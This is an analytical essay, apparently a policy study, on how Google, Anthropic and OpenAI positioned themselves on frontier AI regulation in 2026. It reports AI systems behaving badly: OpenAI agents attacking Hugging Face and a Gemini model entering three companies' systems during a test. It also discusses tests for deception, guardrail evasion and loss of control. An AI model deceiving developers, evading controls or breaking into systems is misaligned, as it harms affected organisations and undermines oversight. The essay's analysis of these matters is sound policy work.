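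All three authors want the United States to set the terms, and all three work for companies that can afford lawyers and security staff. Axios reports that critics fear such rules would entrench the largest companies. The plans are therefore compatible with an interest in raising costs for rivals, especially start-ups and open-source developers. That interest is much the same for all three companies, so it can't explain why Amodei asked for immediate power to block releases and Hassabis didn't.

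Amodei's request came less than two years after he wrote that prescriptive rules might soon make sense. A company sincerely waiting for the science to mature might behave this way, first saying roughly when it would accept stricter rules and later asking for them. But in 2026 he justified the change more by arguing that the risks were now "clearly here" than by citing improvements in testing. His company became more willing to accept rules as the danger grew, which differs slightly from the research explanation's prediction that it would do so as the science matured.

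Altman's plan is a problem for the explanation that Google held back from state and national rules because it was waiting for international ones. OpenAI wanted an international body and still supported the Illinois law, so a company can do both. If Google held back for this reason, it must also have had a reason to think that domestic rules would get in the way, but its policy staff haven't publicly given one.

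Google's policy staff published a plan in June, the same month as Amodei's essay and Anthropic's accompanying framework. These documents are easier to compare than the letters on state bills because both companies were addressing the same government about the same models.

| Question | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers should the rules cover? | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
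| What may an outside reviewer examine? | The unredacted risk report, the most capable models, and answers to reasonable questions | A predefined, standardized set of documents |
| Who sees the findings? | The public, except for confidential information | The regulator, in confidence |
| What happens before a release? | A third party tests the model, and an agency may block it | The company attests that it followed its own framework; outside tests of models may follow once standards exist |

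Google says the audit reports should stay confidential because someone could misuse the security findings and the reports might reveal intellectual property. Both concerns are reasonable, but Anthropic's framework addresses them by barring reviewers from disclosing confidential details while letting them publish their criticisms. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, also recommends public summaries with narrow exceptions for security and trade secrets. The science being immature doesn't justify hiding whether a company followed its own procedures. Full confidentiality mainly protects the company from embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits, which supports the commercial explanation.

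The omission of loss of control is harder to excuse in this plan than in the letters of 2024. By June 2026, Amodei was asking Washington for mandatory tests of loss of control, and Google DeepMind had committed to assessing misalignment in its own models. Google's policy staff proposed a regulator that would develop scientific benchmarks, among other tasks, but limited those benchmarks to cyber and weapons risks. If tests for loss of control were too immature for a law, this regulator would have been a sensible place to improve them. A model that escapes human control is surely a matter of national security too, so the plan's focus on national security doesn't explain the omission.

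### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. No company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would overtake it.

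In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day. The copy has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. These figures don't show how common the view was inside each company, because the companies differ greatly in size. Some of Google DeepMind's leaders signed, including Anca Dragan, the head of AI safety and alignment, and Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Notebookcheck reports that Shane Legg signed too.

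Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Google is not known to have endorsed it.

Endorsing the letter committed a company to nothing, so the endorsements from Anthropic and OpenAI are weak evidence of sincerity. For the same reason, Google's silence is more informative. The signatories wanted an international effort, so a company that hoped to leave binding rules to international bodies should have found the letter easy to support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a company would endorse the letter with probability 0.8 and a purely commercial one with probability 0.5. They would then stay silent with probabilities 0.2 and 0.5, so Google's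 silence favors the commercial explanation over the international one by 2.5 to 1.

Innocent reasons for the silence would lower this ratio. Hassabis had published his own plan earlier in July, and Google may have preferred to promote that. Google's lawyers may also have worried about its antitrust cases, since an agreement among competitors to slow down could look like collusion. The signatories wanted governments to coordinate any slowdown, which reduces that danger, but a cautious lawyer might still have advised against signing.

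### How far the companies are comparable

Google earns most of its money from search and advertising, sells cloud services and is defending itself in antitrust cases. It needs the goodwill of the same legislators on many subjects, so it has more reason than Anthropic to avoid a public fight over one AI bill. It also rarely takes public positions on state bills, so its silence on SB 53 and SB 315 may be weak evidence of its view of AI safety.

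Anthropic's support for regulation is also hard to interpret, because the company markets itself on safety. A law that requires practices Anthropic already follows would cost it less than it would cost competitors that have yet to adopt them. Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state and local governments, said SB 315 would "establish a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet". A company could want such a baseline out of conviction or to burden its rivals.

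Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence of conviction. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let its technology be used for surveillance of US citizens or in autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon sought Google's and OpenAI's agreement to the terms Anthropic had rejected (Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026)). Google reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that April. Refusing such a large customer is expensive, even if it improves a company's reputation somewhat. The dispute wasn't about misalignment, though. Google and Anthropic are also not pure rivals, since Google's parent, Alphabet, has invested in Anthropic, according to BTW Media's *Anthropic thinks benefits of California's AI bill may outweigh costs*.

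OpenAI is the more useful comparison because its position changed while the race continued. It opposed a state safety law in 2024, but by 2026 it was testifying for one with mandatory audits. Competition therefore doesn't push every developer to resist regulation, and the race alone can't explain Google's position. Broader commercial interests could still explain it, if each company supports the rules that suit its own business.

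Google's other interests and Anthropic's reputation also don't fully explain the differences between the two companies' June 2026 plans. Search, advertising and antitrust cases might make Google quieter, but it published a detailed plan in which audit findings would stay confidential and the benchmarks would leave out loss of control. Anthropic's reputation may explain why it asked for more, but not why Google left out a danger that its own laboratory assesses. Google's choices favor the commercial explanation over the research one, but only moderately, because another part of its plan fits the research explanation well. Google proposed to start with audits of procedure and to require outside tests of the models only after scientists had validated the benchmarks.

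## What did Google do in 2026 when the explanations predicted different things?

In the summer of 2026, Google's policy staff and Hassabis each proposed a new US body to oversee frontier models. Hassabis went further than the policy staff, asking that the body look for deception and eventually keep models that failed its tests off the American market. Nine days after he published his plan, members of Congress introduced a bill that would impose binding rules on the companies developing these models, which gave Google specific legislation to support or oppose.

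### The essay of 14 July

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, wrote that AGI was probably only a few years away and that progress was outpacing researchers' understanding of the technology. He blamed an intense commercial and geopolitical race. His plan has five steps:

1. The United States sets up a standards body modeled on FINRA, the private organization that oversees stockbrokers under federal supervision. Its board includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives. AI companies pay most of the cost, so that it can afford leading researchers and enough computing power for large tests.
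2. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above a threshold counts as a frontier model, whatever country it comes from and whether its developer keeps it closed or releases it openly. All other models are exempt.
3. Developers voluntarily share each frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release.
4. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the US market.
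5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can tighten the system, for example by coordinating a slowdown among the leading developers.

The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. Hassabis also suggested testing AI agents for signs of deception and attempts to bypass safety guardrails. Such tests check for misalignment, which Google's policy staff had left out of their own proposals to Washington. He also wanted models to produce reasoning that humans can read, which is needed for the monitoring that Google DeepMind had proposed in 2025.

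Developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and withhold them from developers, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would revise the tests often, perhaps every quarter at first. This part of the plan is a sensible answer to Shevlane and colleagues' warning about training on the test.

Hassabis was vague about how testing would move from voluntary to mandatory. He didn't say who would decide that the tests worked, what result would show that they did, or what would happen if the labs and the body disagreed. The voluntary stage is also less demanding than some reports suggested. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, gave the period before launch as at least 30 days, but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days", so a developer could comply by handing over a model a week before launch.

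### Whose proposal was it?

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* described the essay as a "personal manifesto". Hassabis published it on his own Substack page, but he signed it as chief executive of Google DeepMind, and he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories. In a Bloomberg interview that appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, he said he had discussed the plan with virtually every major AI company. Google's management very likely knew about it before he published the essay.

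Google's policy staff had also proposed an industry-funded regulator, called a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), 19 days earlier in the June white paper. Hassabis mentioned neither FARO nor the white paper in his essay, and the two proposals differ in relevant ways.

| Question | Google's white paper, 25 June | Hassabis's essay, 14 July |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count? | At first, those trained with more than 10^26 operations; later, those with dangerous cyber or weapons abilities | Those above a threshold on regularly updated benchmarks |
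| Does anyone test for deception? | Not mentioned | Yes, in tests of AI agents |
| What happens before release? | The company attests that it followed its own framework; outside audits of the model could become mandatory later | Voluntary review at first; later the model must pass |
| Can the body slow development? | Not mentioned | Yes, by coordinating the leading developers |
| Who sits on the board? | Independent directors and industry representatives | Independent experts and open-source representatives; he told Axios that independents should be the majority |
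| What about other countries? | They would automatically accept models that FARO has verified | The US body would be a starting point for shared international standards |

Google therefore officially supported an industry-funded US regulator by the time Hassabis wrote. He added the deception tests and the slowdown. The two proposals were closer on mandatory testing, since Google accepted that outside audits of models could one day become compulsory. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, made the plan sound milder by describing the audits as voluntary.

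Two weeks after the essay, Walker had a good chance to adopt the additions. On the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), host Kevin Frazier pressed him about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Frazier called it a loss of control and asked whether the country needed something more drastic than a FINRA for AI, such as a kill switch. Walker replied that FARO would complement testing by national laboratories and classified agencies, and he listed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. When Frazier returned to kill switches at the end, Walker said the goal was to build safe models so that nobody would reach a "break glass" moment.

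Neither man brought up the essay. Asked about loss of control, Walker could have pointed to the deception tests his colleague Hassabis had just proposed, but he again spoke only of weapons and cyberattacks. Google's policy staff may have left misalignment out of earlier documents because nobody had asked about it, but this time somebody had. Walker also didn't reject anything Hassabis had proposed, and Pichai is not known to have commented on the essay in public. At most, the evidence shows that Google endorsed the institution and left it to Hassabis to call for the deception tests and the slowdown.

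### What the critics said

The plan won over some people who usually dislike regulation. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya encouraged Hassabis, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026). Kahn reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, thought the plan had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. Such praise helps a proposal in Washington, but it is also a reason to suspect that the proposal is mild.

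Most critics objected to FINRA as a model. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favoring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, found that FINRA labeled no high-risk brokerages "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, although by SLCG's own analysis at least 13 deserved the label.

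The technology analysts Kahn quotes were blunter. Nader Henein of Gartner said that "self-regulation is not viable", and Carmi Levy called the plan self-serving. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* also used "self-serving" to describe the version Hassabis presented to the G7 in June, but still considered the offer worth accepting.

Hassabis had partial answers. Federal oversight, a board with an independent majority and tests the companies hadn't seen would all make it harder for developers to control the body. Requiring models to pass the tests before release would also avoid the problem Bennett described, since a company couldn't pay a fine and launch anyway. But that requirement would apply only in the mandatory stage, and until then the body would have less power over AI developers than FINRA has over brokers.

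Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs research at the nonprofit LawZero, criticized this weakness. He understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones, along with independent audits. Hassabis had supported outside auditors in the essay, but he gave no roadmap beyond saying that formal rules "could quickly follow".

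In its own version, Google wanted FARO's board to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race". Gondwe objected that this could turn a company's release schedule into a national interest, and argued that a regulator should be free to delay a model because the evidence is incomplete. Hassabis did not ask the body to strike this balance, although he too wanted policy to promote innovation.

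Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). According to Kahn's account of the same report, the Securities and Exchange Commission would oversee the proposed body, as it oversees FINRA.

### How the essay fits the three explanations

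The research explanation fits the essay best, because Hassabis wanted the tests to be required only once they were proven to work. He also asked for tests of deception, although they are among the least mature. That makes sense if the voluntary stage is meant to improve them.

His proposal would fit this explanation better if he had said what proof would justify making the tests mandatory. For example, he could have proposed that the body plant known faults in a set of models and make its tests mandatory once they caught nine out of ten. With no such standard, the tests could stay voluntary forever without contradicting anything he wrote.

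The international explanation fits poorly, because Hassabis asked for a national body first and hoped that other countries would follow. Walker was more explicit when Frazier asked him whether an international scheme should come before an American one. He answered that "you can pursue parallel tracks", with a strong role for American leadership. This was only an interview, but if Google had wanted to defer to international bodies, Walker would have had no reason to avoid saying so.

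The best evidence for the commercial explanation is the timing. In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. With no established procedure to follow, the company negotiated for two and a half weeks to get them released. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the crackdown had been "a bit of a wake-up call". He told Bloomberg that Google was also talking to the government about its newest models, and that handling this case by case wasn't sustainable. Any company with a model close to release would prefer a 30-day review to an open-ended freeze.

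This motive differs from wanting to hurt competitors. The improvised system was delaying Anthropic and OpenAI while Google's flagship model wasn't ready anyway, so a company that only wanted to hurt its rivals would have left the system alone. Hassabis's plan would have made releases more predictable for Anthropic and OpenAI as well as for Google.

The timing also partly supports the research explanation. Hassabis had been working on the plan for months before the freeze. He told Bloomberg that he published it because of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, which he called a "warning shot". But a new danger and a new threat to business appeared within weeks of each other, and either could have prompted him to publish.

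The voluntary stage would have placed almost no burden on Google. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had already agreed in May to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had made equivalent agreements in 2024. Gemini 3.5 Pro had also missed its June release date, so a month of testing could have fitted inside the delay.

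The mandatory stage might even have made Google money. It would cover open models from abroad, and a rule that keeps an untested foreign model off the US market protects Google's sales. In the week after the essay, Kahn described how Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had almost equaled the best American models. Hassabis gave a safety reason for covering such models, telling Axios that within 18 months open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous abilities. The concern is real, because a developer can't recall a model that anyone can download.

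The essay therefore makes the research explanation somewhat more likely, the international one less likely, and the commercial one about as likely as before. The change is small because publishing the essay didn't commit Google to anything.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. They had developed it from a 269-page draft they published in June. Obernolte wanted "clear rules of the road", and the sponsors promised one national standard in place of a patchwork of state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of duties, each adding to the one before.

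| Developer | Who belongs to the tier | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Publish a safety framework and follow it; pay for an annual independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
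| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Give a licensed outside verifier access to unredacted records at any time |

The bill counts revenue and spending over three years and includes affiliated companies, so Google would almost certainly be in the top tier. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

Misalignment is well covered. Critical safety incidents include loss of control. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a planned test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

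Two parts of the July bill would have helped Google. Section 9 would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said the section was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. Section 8 would make the emergency order the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would have been valuable that summer, when, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026), the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

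In exchange for these benefits, Google would have had to accept much more intrusive audits than the confidential document reviews it had proposed. Under the bill, verifiers could ask for unredacted records at any time, and developers would have to publish a redacted version of the annual audit. A company guided only by commercial interests might have decided either way in July.

The bargain changed in November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. On 19 November Trahan published a new summary of the bill with floor preemption. This would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text wasn't public by the end of that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new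 version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

Floor preemption, which lets stricter state laws survive, has nothing to do with the science of alignment. If Google accepted the July bill but fought the November one for that reason, the research explanation would have trouble accounting for the difference. The commercial explanation could account for it, because Google would still face federal audits but lose its protection from state ones. The added duties complicate the comparison slightly, because Google could have an honest technical objection to an audit of self-improving AI.

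Google has no known public position on either version. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, includes praise for the July bill from research institutes and advocacy groups, but none from AI developers. Google's federal lobbying reports couldn't establish its position, because Google doesn't have to disclose in them which side it took.

More than four months after a federal bill on frontier safety was introduced, Google had neither endorsed it nor said what was wrong with it, although it was the kind of law Google had said it wanted. Google's habit of staying silent on state bills doesn't explain this, because the company does endorse federal bills that cost it nothing. On a page about jobs and training, it endorses several by number, including one to educate the public about AI that Obernolte himself co-sponsored.

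Trade groups were only slightly more forthcoming. TechNet welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation" but did not endorse the bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) campaigned for a single national rulebook and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said on 1 December that lawmakers should first define what an AI audit measures. He suggested borrowing from the International Organization for Standardization. His argument matches the research explanation, but neither group's statement shows what Google wants.

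### An accord, a slowdown and a test that went wrong

On 29 September Google and five other technology companies signed an accord with the White House on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that wanted to avoid binding rules had good reason to sign, because a promise to supervise oneself is a standard argument against a law. A company worried about misalignment would also have signed, so Google's signing barely helps us tell which explanation is right.

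Google can no longer easily argue that auditing is premature. By signing the accord, it accepted, as it had in its white paper, that an outside auditor could do useful work now, before researchers had agreed on substantive standards. If it objects to the audits in the FRONTIER Act, it will have to object to their scope, their publication or the penalties.

Hassabis also supported Dario Amodei's call that September to slow AI development. This was consistent with what he had said at Davos in January and written in July, so it added little new evidence. He had stopped running DeepMind day to day in August and could no longer decide on his own to slow Gemini.

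Google did not choose the third event. After a press report, it confirmed that a Gemini model had entered the computer systems of three companies during a test. The case is uncomfortably similar to DeepMind's own example of the AI system that books movie tickets. Whether it was misalignment in the same sense depends on what the testers had instructed the model to do and whether the model detected that it had left the test.

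Google confirmed the story only after the press reported it, and that order matters for judging its motives. An unprompted account would have been embarrassing and perhaps legally risky, and it would have given researchers and legislators a concrete case of the danger DeepMind had been describing for years. Google would have deserved credit for volunteering that account, but it doesn't for confirming what journalists already knew. It may have had good reasons to wait, such as an unfinished investigation or a promise of discretion to the three companies, and it may have told officials privately.

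Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report a loss of control to a new official in the Commerce Department, whether or not the press knew about it. Lawyers could argue over whether the Gemini case met the Act's definition of a loss of control, but the only evidence they would need is a record of what the model did.

### The decisions still to come

The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, when its sponsors would have to introduce it again. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December, Trahan was still rewriting the bill, and none of the three speakers on the panel that Keith reported on was confident that a comprehensive federal law would pass within 12 months.

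| Decision | When | If Google's motive is commercial | If it is waiting for research | If it is waiting for international rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten FRONTIER Act | From January 2027 | Opposes floor preemption, open access for verifiers and published audits | Accepts audits and incident reports; objects to standards that nobody can measure | Asks for the law to give way to an international standard |
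| US standards body | Hassabis wanted it running by the end of 2026 | Joins while testing is voluntary, then finds the tests unready when they could block a release | States beforehand what would prove the tests, and accepts mandatory testing once they meet it | Presses for the body to hand its powers to an international one |
| Congressional oversight of safety incidents | 2027 | Discloses what it must about the Gemini test | Publishes a technical account that others can learn from | Shares the account with foreign testing institutes too |
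| Utah's AI safety bill | 2027 session | Stays silent, or leaves the opposition to trade groups | Has little reason to object | Asks Utah to wait |
| Illinois audits | From 2028 | Promises less in its safety framework, so that auditors have less to check | Keeps the framework detailed and adds tests as they improve | No clear prediction |

The benchmark for verifiers is the clause in the FRONTIER Act that best tests the explanations. Verifiers would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody knows how to calculate this, so a company that cares about the science has good reason to oppose the benchmark and could propose a narrower question instead. If Google left the benchmark alone and fought the verifiers' open access to records, it would be acting as the commercial explanation predicts.

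An endorsement of the rewritten bill would be weaker evidence of Google's views than opposition would be, because Google could support a strict law to please the new Democratic majority without expecting it to take effect. President Trump could veto the bill, and in March his administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Better evidence that Google supported the bill would be spending money to defend the audit clauses in committee, or continuing to back the bill after the president had agreed to sign it.

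The new majority has also made it harder for Google to stay silent. Democrats and outside groups have indicated that oversight in the next Congress will cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. If a committee asks about the Gemini test, Google's policy staff will have to discuss an AI system's unwanted behavior with American lawmakers on the record. Limiting their answer to the facts of that test would be normal legal caution, but Google could also tell the committee what rules would have helped, which it has not yet done for misalignment.

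State bills offer earlier and smaller tests of the explanations. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. Google wrote in June that it had supported state laws of roughly this kind. Utah's legislators are also considering mandatory audits and looking for a way to stop companies from choosing lenient auditors.
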